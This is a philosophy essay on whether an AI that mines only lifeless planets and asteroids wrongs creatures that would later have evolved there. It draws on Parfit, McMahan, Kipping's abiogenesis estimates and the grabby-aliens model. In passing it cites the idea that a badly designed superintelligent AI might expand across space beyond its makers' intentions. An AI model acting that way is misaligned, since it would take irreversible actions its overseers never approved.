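# Whether an AI That Uses Only Lifeless Worlds Could Harm Potential Future Life: Potential and Actual Beings in Population Ethics

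## An AI that uses only lifeless worlds, and the objection to it

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist, how many will exist and how well their lives will go. Most of its standard cases concern humans, such as whether to have a child, whether to use up a resource that later generations will want, or how to bury nuclear waste. The same questions arise about a planet on which nothing has ever lived but something might. Suppose that an advanced AI takes such a planet apart and builds computers from it. Nobody dies or loses a home. But if the planet would one day have produced creatures able to enjoy their lives, those creatures will now never exist. Philosophers disagree about whether the AI has wronged them, partly because they disagree about whether beings who never exist can be wronged.

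### The case

An AI needs matter and energy to grow, and on Earth it could hardly take much of either without displacing living things. Suppose that, to avoid this, it expands only into places that have matter and energy but no life, such as airless rocks, asteroids and sterile planets. Sparse-resource expansion is a working label for this policy. A lifeless world is a planet, moon or asteroid on which nothing is alive now, even if life might arise there later. Conversion means turning such a world's matter or energy into computing equipment.

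Several writers have predicted something close to this. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber told the AI for Good Global Summit that AIs will notice, as humans did long ago, that most resources are in space rather than in Earth's thin biosphere. Campa, Szocik and Braddock (2019), in *Why space colonization will be fully automated*, expect machines to settle space on the grounds that mining there is very profitable and humans cannot survive there for long. IEET (2019), a think tank where Campa is a fellow, presented automated colonisation as a possible way to keep humankind and a hostile AI from competing for the same resources.

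In these forecasts the AI goes to lifeless places because the resources are there. In the forum post *Advanced AI, Space, Life, Logics, Ethics*, a superintelligence uses asteroid metals and sunlight away from Earth, and also protects every life form it meets. It does this out of self-interest, because biological life could produce intelligence again after a catastrophe that destroyed the machines. The post deals only with life that the AI encounters, though the same motive might be expected to cover worlds where life has yet to start.

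The most detailed recent account comes from Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. His subject is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the Galaxy is old enough for some civilisation to have spread across it and yet nobody has found a trace of one. Ivliev argues that a civilisation whose AI can run and extend industry away from its home planet would have strong reasons to send out probes, if only as backups, and that it would do so quietly. In his illustration each probe weighs about 10 kilograms and travels at one per cent of the speed of light. The civilisation launches one to each of some 10,000 star systems within 100 light years, at a rate of about one a year. If each successful probe builds two or three more from local materials, between a million and a billion of them exist within a few million years. (Ivliev calls this "sparse seeding", which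 concerns the number of probes and has nothing to do with avoiding life.)

Ivliev then considers the objection that ethical civilisations would avoid interfering with biospheres. He finds it plausible, and thinks such civilisations might watch living worlds without landing, use airless bodies, and seed only sterile planets with life. Some expanders might accept this constraint, but he does not predict that all of them would. His expanders also use few resources, and a probe that mines part of an asteroid does not stop any beings from evolving. The moral problem arises only if an AI takes much more, or moves on from airless rocks to sterile planets with air and water.

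The case is still far off. Ivliev puts the industrial threshold roughly 50 to 200 years away, an estimate he calls heuristic. When he wrote in June 2026, no machine could repair or replicate itself beyond Earth without supplies from Earth.

### Why the expander would arrive first

An AI might often reach a world before life arises there, so a rule against disturbing living worlds could leave out much of what matters. On Ivliev's figures, a probe travelling at one per cent of light speed crosses the Galactic disk in about ten million years, whereas evolution on Earth took billions. Another forum post, *Colonialism in space*, assumes probes five times as fast and concludes that an AI could colonise the whole Galaxy in a period several hundred times shorter than intelligent life might take to appear in a given star system. Its example is Epsilon Eridani, a star less than a billion years old.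 If that star had an Earth-like planet, intelligent life might appear there in another four or five billion years. The star is about ten light years away, so one of Ivliev's probes would arrive in about a thousand years and could well find the planet lifeless.

According to the post, a planet that might produce intelligent life has some kind of right to its own star system. The post divides explorers into good ones, who keep small outposts and protect the system, and evil ones, who take most of what is there. A commenter suggests an intermediate type, who would take any system where life has not arisen or is still simple, but spare those with complex multicellular life. This is sparse-resource expansion with a more permissive threshold. A reasonably well-meaning AI might drift into this position because it requires giving up little and sounds considerate.

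Writers on space exploration had raised the worry earlier. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015) lists questions that starflight would force on philosophers, including whether it is moral to colonise planets that harbour life "or which may do so in the future", what responsibilities an artificially intelligent probe would have and, conversely, whether spreading life might be a duty. Much of the ethics of terraforming, the remaking of other planets to resemble Earth, depends on a simpler test. Schwartz (2013), in *The Moral Permissibility of Terraforming*, observes that the main positions in environmental philosophy apply differently depending on whether life of any kind exists on the planet. Where it does, views that value non-human life can support a prohibition. The objection to sparse-resource expansion is that this test covers only life that already exists.

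### The argument with a victim

Welfare is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. The objector can then argue as follows.

1. Some lifeless worlds, if the AI left them alone, would come to hold beings with welfare.
2. Conversion prevents those beings from existing.
3. Preventing a good life harms the being who would have lived it.
4. That harm counts morally as harm to existing beings does.

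It follows that an AI that converts those lifeless worlds does something as objectionable as ruining the lives of an existing population, and that its care to displace nobody does not excuse it.

These steps need different kinds of support. Astronomers and biologists can study whether a lifeless world would have produced anyone, though their estimates of how often life arises differ enormously. Whether conversion would prevent this depends on what the AI takes. Mining a small moon might not change a planet's prospects for life, but removing the planet's water would. Observation can't settle the claims about harm, because a person could know a planet's whole future with and without conversion and still not know whether its unborn inhabitants have a complaint.

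The third premise is also limited to good lives, and life that evolves in the wild may include a great deal of hunger, disease and predation. If preventing a good life harms its subject, then preventing a miserable one presumably benefits its subject, and a full account would have to include both. The argument therefore needs the further assumption that good lives predominate, since otherwise it could support conversion.

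Much of the argument's appeal comes from the thought that a young, wet planet has potential, in the sense of a capacity to become something else. The planet exists even though its creatures do not, so there seems to be something to be morally concerned about. On this view, the concern should grow with the likelihood that life will arise. The Earth was also lifeless soon after it formed. Few people can be indifferent to the thought that visitors might have dismantled it then, and it seems inconsistent to condemn those visitors but permit an AI to do the same elsewhere.

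This reversal does not establish that the visitors would have harmed anyone. Everyone who finds it alarming already exists, and so has a life to imagine losing. If the visitors had gone ahead, no humans would have existed to lose anything. The thought experiment does show how much people value being alive, and perhaps how much value the Earth's history contains.

Defenders of expansion have a familiar reply that the actual outweighs the merely potential. People make the same reply in the abortion debate when they say that the woman is an actual person and the fetus at most a potential one. The reply can mean two things. It can mean that when the interests of actual and potential beings conflict, the actual ones win. That helps the AI only if an actual being has something important at stake, and an AI with a million other rocks to choose from may have very little at stake in this one. The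 reply can also mean that potential beings have no moral weight at all, so that even a trivial gain would justify conversion. This is a much stronger claim and needs its own argument. Some people also misapply the word "potential" by using the same reply to justify using up resources that future generations will need. Those generations are going to exist, so they are not merely potential.

### The argument without a victim

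An objector may give up the claim that conversion harms the unborn creatures and still object to it. Conversion could make the outcome worse without being worse for anybody. This version keeps the first two premises and changes the rest:

1. Some lifeless worlds, if the AI left them alone, would come to hold beings with good lives.
2. Conversion prevents those lives.
3. Other things being equal, an outcome without those lives is worse than an outcome with them, even if it is worse for nobody.
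4. There is a moral reason not to make the outcome worse.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought an act can be wrong even if it is worse for no one, and his examples have shaped the discussion. In one of them, the Risky Policy, from *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, a community chooses between two energy policies. Both are safe for two centuries. The riskier one gives people a higher standard of living during that time, then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. But a large policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive their children, and a child conceived in a different month would be a different child. After two centuries, everyone alive under the riskier policy is someone who would never have existed under the safe one. The victims' lives are worth living on the whole, so the choice is not worse for them, or for anyone else who ever lives.

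Parfit rejects the claim, which he calls Wrongs Require Victims, that a choice cannot be wrong if we know it will be worse for no one. His best evidence is a case about two medical programmes, with money for only one. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that would handicap the child, and treat it. The second would test women before they conceive, and advise those with a different condition to wait two months, after which it disappears. Each would mean 1,000 fewer handicapped births a year. If the state cancels the first, some people will be able to say they would have been born healthy but for that decision. If it cancels the second, nobody can say this, because women who waited would have had different children. Parfit is inclined to judge the programmes equally worthwhile. Anyone who agrees accepts that something can be bad without being worse for any particular person.

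That does not establish the objection to conversion, because in the medical case the same number of children are born whichever programme goes ahead. Parfit's (1984) principle for such cases, in *The Non-Identity Problem*, is that if the same number of people would ever live in either of two outcomes, it would be worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. He separates these Same Number Choices from Different Number Choices, which change how many people there are, and says that his principle does not cover the latter. Converting a planet that would have produced life is an extreme Different Number Choice, since one outcome has a whole population and the other, leaving aside any minds on the AI's computers, has nobody. Someone can agree with Parfit about both medical programmes and still hold that an empty planet is no worse than a populated one.

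Denying that wrongs require victims therefore removes an obstacle to the argument but leaves its third premise unsupported. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* raises the remaining question of whether our obligations stop at creating additional good for each existing and future person, or extend to merely possible people or, more generally, to the universe.

### Which beings are at issue

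That question relies on distinctions that people often blur when they talk about "future people". An existing being is alive now, while a future being is not alive yet but will be. Both are actual beings, meaning that they really exist at some time, whether past, present or future, so Cleopatra is also an actual being. A merely possible being could have existed but never does.

A separate distinction is between choice-dependent beings, which exist under some of the agent's options but not others, and choice-independent beings, which exist under all of them. The two distinctions are easy to confuse. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *How Important Is Population Ethics?* defines a merely possible person as one whose future existence depends on what we do now. Its example is Linda, who would have had a happy life if Lucia and Leo had met, but they never do. The same post also applies the term to the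 people who will enjoy a healthier climate if governments act, because climate policy alters who is born. If governments do act, those people will be as real as anyone now living, and will differ only in that their existence depended on the choice. Linda and the creatures that would have lived on a planet the AI has converted are merely possible in a stricter sense, because they never exist.

A buried hazard illustrates the difference. Somebody buries a tank of poison under a hillside, and in 500 years the casing fails and injures the people who live there. None of them exists today, but the act harms them if they would have lived there anyway, because without it they would have been uninjured. Parfit gives a smaller example, in which broken glass left in a wood wounds a child a century later, and he doesn't think the delay excuses the act. He also regards discounting future harms as indefensible,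 pointing out that at five per cent a year, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

If Parfit is right about time, nobody can dismiss the creatures of a young planet because they lie a billion years ahead. The difficulty is that conversion determines whether the planet ever has life, whereas the glass wounds a child who walks through the wood. *Possible People* separates ordinary harms, which fall on existing or future people whose existence does not depend on the harmful act, from "existential" harms, which an act inflicts by causing someone to exist. Conversion is neither, because it does not hurt anyone who exists anyway and does not bring anyone into a wretched life. If it harms those it prevents from existing, the harm belongs to a third class, and anyone who claims this has to explain how such a harm works.

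Undetected life is a separate problem because it already exists. Reason's *Does Mars Have Rights?* reports that some researchers believe Martian organisms may have retreated to warm refuges underground as the planet's oceans dried up and froze. An AI that converted such a world, believing it lifeless, would break its own rule by mistake. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, discusses a similar risk in schemes to seed barren planets with microbes from Earth. A planet might turn out to have life already, and the seeders would then want a kill switch for the microbes they had sent. An AI that discovered life after converting a planet would have no comparable way to correct its mistake.

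Parfit's comparison for this kind of ignorance is an arrow shot into a distant wood. If the archer should have known that somebody might be there, it is gross negligence, even though he cannot say whom he hit. The same holds for an AI that has not looked properly beneath the surface. Take a planet with a one per cent chance of hidden animals, and another with a one per cent chance of producing animals later. Converting the first carries a one per cent chance of killing something that exists. Converting the second carries no chance of that whatever, since if the AI goes ahead its animals never exist at any time. The probabilities match, but only in the first case could there turn out to be a victim of the ordinary sort. (Hidden microbes would be a mixed case: conversion would kill actual organisms, which probably have no welfare, and would also prevent any descendants that might have had it.)

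| Act | Those in question | Do they ever exist if the act goes ahead? | Do they ever exist if it does not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burying the tank | People injured in 500 years | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing the Risky Policy | People injured in the catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Converting a world with undetected life | Organisms already there | Yes, until the AI kills them | Yes |
| Converting a world that would have produced life | Creatures that would have evolved | No | Yes |

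### Planets A, B and C

Three imaginary planets help separate these questions. All three are lifeless today, and the AI has searched them well enough to rule out undetected life. Each would yield the same amount of computing equipment. Planet A is a barren rock with no prospect of life. Planet B is young and wet, and has a 1% chance of producing sentient life (life that can feel) if the AI leaves it alone. Planet C would certainly produce sentient life if left alone. The probabilities are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

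Converting Planet A does not prevent anyone from existing, so neither version of the argument applies to it. Anyone who wants to protect Planet A has to appeal to something other than welfare, such as the value of the rock itself.

On Planet C there is no doubt that sentient creatures would evolve and that conversion would prevent it, so it is the right case for testing the moral premises. If converting Planet C harms nobody, then converting Planet B harms nobody either, however common life turns out to be. The victimless argument might survive this test. A difficulty is that the status of Planet C's creatures depends on what the AI decides. They are actual future beings if it leaves the planet alone, and merely possible beings if it converts the planet. An AI that was going to convert Planet C could truthfully say that doing so would make no actual being worse off, but this would be true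 only because it was going to convert the planet.

Planet B is more like the planets an AI would actually encounter. If moral concern should be proportional to the probability of sentient life, B deserves a hundredth of the concern that C does, which could still be a lot. Suppose that a trillion sentient beings would live on C over its whole history, and as many on B if life started there. The expected number for B is then ten billion. A large expansion would also reach more than one such planet. If the AI converts a hundred planets like B, and their prospects are independent, the probability that at least one of them would have produced sentient life is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If each of the 10,000 star systems in Ivliev's illustration contained one such planet, the AI could expect to prevent sentient life on about a hundred of them, without ever finding out which ones.

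## Which lifeless worlds could have given rise to life

Both arguments against the AI assume that some lifeless worlds would eventually produce creatures with welfare, and that converting those worlds prevents this. Most of the rock and metal an expanding AI would use has almost no chance of producing such creatures. Some worlds might produce them, but estimates of the chance range from near certainty to odds so low that Earth might be the only world where this has happened.

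### What a world needs before life can start

Life as biologists know it needs liquid water, a source of energy, carbon and other elements that can form complex molecules, and enough time to develop. Asteroids are too small to hold an atmosphere, so any water on their surfaces freezes or evaporates. Some had liquid water inside when the solar system was young and radioactive elements kept them warm, but they soon cooled. Mercury has virtually no air, and its day side is hot enough to melt lead. Such places are well suited to building computers, and Planet A, the barren rock, represents all of them.

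An asteroid could conceivably matter to future life if rocks from other stars spread life between planets. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, estimates that an interstellar object hits Earth about once every 200 million years. Life seems to have appeared here within about that time, so if such objects brought it, nearly all of them would have to carry living organisms, which he finds implausible. An AI that mined drifting rocks would therefore probably not stop life from reaching other planets.

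The candidates for Planets B and C are wetter. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping, 2020) takes liquid water and an atmosphere as the basic requirements for life to begin, and Earth had both about 4.4 billion years ago. Requiring an atmosphere may be too strict. Jupiter's moon Europa has almost no air but probably has an ocean under its ice, so an AI that classed every airless body as barren might take some worlds that are not barren.

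A world can also stop being habitable before life starts. As the Sun brightens, Earth will become too hostile for plants in about 0.9 billion years by the estimate Kipping uses, or 1.8 billion by a newer one. Mars once had rivers and lakes, but its surface has probably lost whatever chance it had of starting life. The objection therefore applies mostly to worlds that are young and wet, or that have oceans that will last.

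### Estimating a rate from one planet

Nobody knows how often life begins on a suitable planet, because Earth is the only known example. Life appeared early on Earth, which seems to suggest that it begins fairly easily, since one might expect a longer wait if its origin were very unlikely.

But life may have had to start early for anyone to be here to notice. Suppose intelligent observers always take at least 3.5 billion years to evolve from microbes. Then observers on a planet 4.5 billion years old will always find that life began there in the first billion years, because if it had begun later, they wouldn't have evolved yet. They would find this even if life hardly ever begins anywhere.

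Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, measured how much evidence remains after accounting for this problem. They assume that life on a habitable planet has a constant chance per unit of time, λ, of starting, so the probability that it starts within time t is 1 − e^(−λt). If λ is large, an early start is almost certain. If λ is tiny but life still began soon enough for observers to evolve, it was equally likely to begin at any moment in the interval that left them enough time. The early start therefore favours a large λ over a tiny one by a factor of roughly the length of that interval divided by the time life actually took to begin.

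With optimistic dates, life took 0.2 billion years to start out of a permitted 3 billion, a ratio of 15. With conservative dates, it took 0.8 billion out of 0.9 billion, a ratio of about 1.1, which is hardly evidence at all. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the prior, meaning the probabilities that someone assigns before looking at the evidence. Spiegel and Turner tried three priors that each look reasonably neutral, but two of them more or less fixed the answer in advance. Someone who treats all rates as equally likely ends up confident that life starts easily, while someone who treats all average waiting times as equally likely ends up confident of the opposite.

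Kipping's 2020 analysis makes two improvements. It treats the time that evolution needs as unknown, instead of fixing it in advance, and it compares only the extreme hypotheses that life starts quickly or very slowly on a planet like the early Earth. The minimum odds in favour of a quick start are then T/(2t), where T is the total time for which Earth can support intelligent life (about 5.3 billion years) and t is the time from the first oceans to the first evidence of life. This version of the formula applies when t is short, as it is on most proposed dates. His 2025 update adds an estimate that the last common ancestor of all life today existed 4.2 billion years ago.

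| Earliest evidence of life | Date, billions of years ago | t, billions of years | Minimum odds for a quick start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Western Australia | 3.47 | 0.94 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in ancient zircon crystals (disputed) | 4.1 | 0.30 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last common ancestor | 4.2 | 0.20 | 13 to 1 |

Odds above 10 to 1 count as strong evidence by a common convention, and Kipping claims to have reached that level for the first time. He adds that the date of the common ancestor may turn out to be wrong, and that conditions like those on the early Earth may be rare.

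The odds of 13 to 1 also assume that someone began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely. A chemist who began at 1,000 to 1 against a quick start should now be at about 77 to 1 against. People who study the origin of life have very different starting points, so Kipping's result should move them all toward a quick start but won't bring them into agreement.

*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) tries to eliminate the selection problem. It argues that before life began, Earth was like any other lifeless planet of its type, so we should ask how probable an early start was at that point, when there were no observers to bias the sample. It too finds strong evidence that life starts quickly. But we ask this question about Earth, rather than some other young planet, because life on Earth went on to produce people. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) keeps the older view that the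 early date may reflect selection and says that Kipping's work reduces the uncertainty without removing it.

The most recent analysis, *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* by Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), is also cautious. They show that formulas which had seemed to conflict are compatible, because they treat different facts as already known. They conclude that life's early start does not rule out the pessimistic possibilities. On their account, our existence shows only that the chance of observers arising at a suitable site is not much below one divided by the number of such sites. If the universe has a billion billion suitable planets, that chance could be as low as about one in a billion billion.

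Spiegel and Turner point out that a single case of life with an origin separate from ours would help most. Until somebody finds one, an AI could know a young planet's chemistry in detail and still be badly wrong about how likely the planet is to give rise to life.

### From microbes to creatures with welfare

Even a good estimate of how often life starts would not be enough to determine whether the objection applies, because life would also have to evolve into creatures that can feel. A planet that only ever had bacteria would probably never hold anyone with welfare.

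The hard-steps model, which the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983, is the best-known account of how hard this might be. Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life, and he saw no reason why the pace of evolution should match the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer than any star lasts, it will evolve on only a few planets, and it will tend to appear fairly late, as it did on ours. Carter concluded that the evolution of intelligence required one or two steps so improbable that they never happen on most planets.

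If there are n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to T^n, so with six steps a planet that lasts twice as long has 64 times the chance. On planets where all the steps are completed, they tend to come at roughly even intervals, even if some are much harder than others. Later writers have mostly proposed more steps than Carter did. The most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*.

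Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, agree that these candidates are spaced about as the model predicts, but they doubt that an innovation must have been improbable because it appears to have happened only once. It may have happened several times and left only one surviving line. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic organelles around a hundred million years ago, independently of the much older event that led to plants. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly never have found out. Alternatively, the first lineage to develop an innovation may crowd out later ones, or destroy the conditions that made its own origin possible, as oxygen-producing microbes destroyed the conditions for the origin of life.

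Mills and colleagues suggest that humans evolved late because the Earth took billions of years to become habitable for creatures like us, and each earlier stage of evolution also had to follow a change in the environment. They do not claim to refute the hard-steps model. But if they are right, a young planet where life starts could have a fair chance of eventually producing animals, provided that its environment changes in the right ways. On the hard-steps view, most planets with life have only microbes until they become uninhabitable.

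Much of this literature concerns intelligence, but the objector needs only sentience. A fish or a bird may well have welfare without human-level intelligence, so at least the last of the five candidate steps is unnecessary. Kipping's 2020 paper finds weak odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely re-emerge if Earth's history ran again, but that figure is for beings who can date rocks and do statistics. The chance of sentience must lie between the chance of microbes and the chance of such intelligent beings, which is a wide range. If life starts on one suitable planet in ten, and sentient animals evolve on one in a thousand of the planets with life, then only one suitable planet in ten thousand would produce beings with welfare.

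### How much expanding civilisations prevent

The hard-steps model also underlies the best-known estimate of how far expanding civilisations will spread. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, describe "grabby" civilisations, which expand steadily, visibly change the space they occupy, and stop only where they meet one another. Their model has three parameters:

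- **How often such civilisations arise.** They estimate this by treating humanity's present date as a typical date for one to originate.
- **How fast they expand.** Slow expanders would show up as large patches in our sky. We see none, so they infer that any grabby civilisations expand very fast and arrive not long after their own light.
- **How steeply the chance of one arising grows with time.** This is the power n, which they derive from the number of hard steps. They take 6 as a middle value and 3 to 12 as plausible.

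Hanson and colleagues try to explain why humans appeared so early. Many stars will outlive the Sun, some lasting about two thousand times as long, and if advanced life requires several hard steps, it is far more likely to arise around these stars. They calculate that over 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable beyond 50 billion years. They propose that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that sees an empty sky must have arisen before then.

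On this account, expanding civilisations normally take over young planets before life can arise there. "If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the paper's average of 100 million stars per galaxy, each civilisation would hold between ten trillion and three quadrillion stars. Suppose that only one star in a million has a planet like B, with a 1% chance of sentient life. A civilisation that converted all of those planets would prevent sentient life on between 100,000 and 30 million worlds. If most advanced life would otherwise have arisen in the distant future, this expansion would prevent most of the civilisations that would ever have existed.

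These numbers depend on uncertain assumptions. If geological delays explain much of Earth's timetable, as Mills and colleagues suspect, n is smaller and our early date is less surprising. Our date would also be less surprising if small, long-lived stars rarely have inhabited planets. Brewer and colleagues take our orbiting a larger star as some evidence for this, but they think life around small stars could still be as common as life around stars like the Sun, and could lie mostly in the future. Ivliev points out that if machines expand quietly, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding, which also weakens the argument for very high expansion speeds.

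The model also does not require that a grabby civilisation prevent life inside its borders. It leaves out any civilisation born there because the inhabitants could see that they were inside those borders. An AI could in principle spread through a million galaxies, use only asteroids and planets like Mercury, and leave every planet with water alone.

### Whether another civilisation would take the world anyway

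If expanders are this common, the AI could argue that another expander would have converted the young planet anyway, so its own decision prevented nobody from existing. Tabarrok (2022) makes a similar argument about human extinction in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*. He says that if intelligent life is common, another civilisation will fill the gap we leave, and most of what humanity gains by expanding comes at that civilisation's expense.

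*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* uses the name Civ-Saturation Hypothesis for the underlying claim that most of the resources humanity's successors could obtain will go to some space-faring civilisation whether or not humanity produces one. The evidence is thin, consisting mainly of models like that of Hanson and colleagues, and the post leaves a numerical evaluation for later. The post also presents the hypothesis as a claim about what to bet on when making decisions, rather than about what exists. Its case relies partly on evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. An agent with exact copies elsewhere might then count their choices along with its own, and a crowded universe presumably contains more copies.

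Philosophers disagree about how likely it is that aliens would settle the solar systems we would have settled. The post quotes William MacAskill, who thinks one could reasonably put the probability at 90%, and Toby Ord, who thinks it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, models two civilisations that spread at the same speed through an expanding universe. (He notes that a badly designed superintelligent AI might be such an expander even if its makers had no ambition to expand.) Because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach, slow expanders that start far apart may never meet. Suppose that one civilisation sets out just as it first sees another, three billion light years away. Olson's equations imply that their territories will never touch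 if both travel at less than about 8% of the speed of light. An AI using Ivliev's probes, which travel at 1%, could therefore not use a rival that far away as an excuse.

A nearer or faster rival might well reach a lifeless world before life arose there. Such a world would still have to go through every step from the origin of life to complex animals, and on Earth more than three and a half billion years passed between the last common ancestor of all living things and the spread of complex animals. Hanson and colleagues expect us to meet grabby civilisations within about 200 million to 2 billion years. If they are right, many young planets near us will never have animals unless somebody protects them.

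The AI's defence, that a rival would have used the young planet anyway, works only if the AI could not have protected the planet. Olson assumes that the first civilisation to reach a place owns everything there. If the AI arrives first and can hold what it finds, it can also leave the planet alone and keep others away, so whether the planet's creatures ever exist depends on the AI's choice. Even when the AI could not protect the planet, the defence has an awkward consequence, because two rival expanders could each excuse themselves by pointing to the other.

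### Taking a star's light

An AI can damage a planet without touching it. If it dismantled a body like Mercury, which has no prospect of life, and used the metal to surround the star with solar collectors, the planets further out would lose their light. If one of them were Earth, plants would stop growing, the surface would freeze, and nearly everything living there would die, which would be ordinary harm to beings who already exist.

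The collectors could easily avoid shading the Earth by turning edge-on as they passed between it and the Sun. They could not all stay out of the way permanently, because anything that orbits the Sun has to cross the plane of Earth's orbit. But in a full shell of collectors at Mercury's distance, only about one in 70,000 would be in the way at any moment.

If the outer planet is young and wet but still lifeless, shading it prevents life as surely as taking its water would. An AI that checks only the worlds it mines will miss this, so it also needs to check which other worlds depend on the same star.

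### What the estimates mean for Planets A, B and C

Planet A is probably the most common case, and an AI that took only barren rocks, without blocking other planets' light, would do little wrong under either argument.

Nobody has found a Planet C, and no telescope or chemical survey could currently show that a lifeless planet was certain to produce sentient creatures.

For a young, wet planet like B, the chance of sentient life might be 20%, or it might be one in a trillion, in which case the expected number of beings prevented falls from ten billion to just one. This uncertainty does not justify treating the chance as zero. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life starts readily on such planets, in which case one in ten of them eventually has sentient animals, and a 90% chance that life practically never starts. The overall chance for each planet is then 1%, nearly all of it from the first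 hypothesis, even though that hypothesis is probably false.

The earlier figure of 63% for a hundred such planets assumed that their prospects were independent, but they share the main uncertainty, which is how easily life starts. On the figures just given, converting all hundred has a 90% chance of preventing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing sentient life on about ten worlds, so the expected number of such worlds is still one.

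## When something has the potential to become a living being

Suppose the AI could be sure that a lifeless world would produce sentient creatures, as Planet C would. It would still be unclear who or what could have a complaint about conversion today, because the creatures would not exist yet. People who say that the planet has potential are in effect suggesting that the planet, which does exist, might stand in for them. Philosophers have argued for decades over a similar claim in the abortion debate, where an embryo exists but a person may not. Most replies to the claim about planets come from that debate, although planets differ from embryos in a way that makes the claim much harder to defend.

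### Potential, possibility and probability

Potential is the capacity to become something else, and it must belong to something that exists now, whereas a being can be possible without anything that could become it. Linda, who would have had a happy life if Lucia and Leo had met, was possible even before there were any humans, when nothing had the capacity to become her. Warren (1977), in *Do Potential People Have Moral Rights?*, accepts that the people of the twenty-fifth century are in some sense potential people now, because the earth's resources and the reproductive capacities of the living are enough to produce them. But she sets these "remote potentialities" aside and reserves the term for entities that exist now and can develop into people. The creatures of Planet C are therefore not potential beings by her definition while the planet is lifeless. If anything there has potential, it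 must be the planet or something on it.

Potential also differs from probability. *The Ethics of Killing* (McMahan, 2002) gives the example of a seed in a severe drought, which still has the potential to become a plant even if no rain will come and its chance of growing is zero. Conversely, people will very probably be alive in the twenty-fifth century, though the eggs and sperm that will produce them do not exist yet.

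Some philosophers have tried to tie potential to probability. McMahan discusses Jeffrey Reiman's proposal that a thing has the potential to become something only if things of its kind usually do. Reiman concludes that a zygote, or newly fertilised egg, is not a potential human being, because fewer than a third of conceptions lead to a live birth. McMahan finds this odd, since some zygotes do become human beings. He thinks a thing has potential as long as it can develop in that way. Planet B has no potential on Reiman's test, because its chance of producing sentient life is only 1%, but it has potential on McMahan's, just as Planet C does. Neither result suits someone who thinks that moral concern should grow steadily with the chance of life, but that person could appeal to probability without mentioning potential.

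### Developing from within

Aristotle distinguished the power to bring about a change from the power to undergo one. A block of marble has only the passive power to become a statue, because somebody has to carve it. An acorn has a source of growth within it and will become an oak if it has soil, water and light. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle says that earth is not potentially a human being, because it would first have to turn into seed. He doubts whether even the seed qualifies before it has reached the right place and begun to change.

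Philosophers who think an embryo's potential matters usually mean active potential. Eberl (2010) prefers to call the embryo a person with potential rather than a potential person, because it can develop itself while remaining the same individual. Critics tend to use a looser notion. Burgess (2010) complains in *Potential and foetal value* that the argument defenders of potential make bears very little resemblance to the one critics attack. Burgess thinks the argument clearly fails if "potential" has its ordinary modern meaning.

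The loose notion includes far too much. McMahan points out that if a thing has the potential to become anything someone could physically turn it into while it continues to exist, then a dog is a potential person, since gene therapy might one day give it a mind like ours. By the same standard, Planet A has the potential for life, because an AI could bring it air, water and microbes. Planet C also has the potential to become a very large number of computers. Converting it would realise that potential and frustrate another, and the loose notion gives no reason to prefer either.

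One way to narrow the notion is to count only what a thing can become in its normal environment, without further help. A fetus in the womb can become a person, but a dog in its usual surroundings cannot. Likewise, Planet C can produce life under its own star, but Planet A can't. McMahan notices, however, that what counts as normal changes with technology. A hundred years ago, babies with certain heart defects could not grow up. Some now can because surgeons perform transplants, although the babies themselves are no different. The problem is worse for planets. If Hanson and colleagues are right about how far expanding civilisations spread, one of these civilisations will normally take a young planet. Planet C would then lack the potential for life merely because the universe was crowded.

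Even so, Planet C seems more like the acorn than the marble, since nobody has to shape it. An objector could reasonably insist that it has some kind of active potential.

### Becoming something and giving rise to it

Whether a thing develops from within is a separate question from whether it will still exist afterwards. McMahan calls a thing's potential identity-preserving if the thing would still exist after becoming what it has the potential to become. His example is Prince Charles, who was not yet king when McMahan wrote and is the same man now that he is. In other cases, a thing ceases to exist and gives rise to something new. If McMahan's wooden desk went through a wood chipper, people would say it had become sawdust, but the desk would no longer exist. A sperm and an egg likewise cease to exist when they form a zygote.

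Sometimes the first thing survives alongside the second. McMahan uses a case from Derek Parfit to show that a lump of bronze and the statue made from it are two things, even though the lump seems to become the statue. If someone scoops out nearly all the bronze from inside the statue and makes coins of it, the lump is gone but the hollow statue remains.

| Thing that exists now | What people say it could become | Does it develop from within? | Would it be the same thing afterwards? |
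|---|---|---|---|
| Acorn | Oak | Yes | Yes |
| Prince | King | No | Yes |
| Desk | Sawdust | No | No |
| Early fetus, according to McMahan | Person | Yes | No |
| Planet C | Sentient creature | Perhaps | No |

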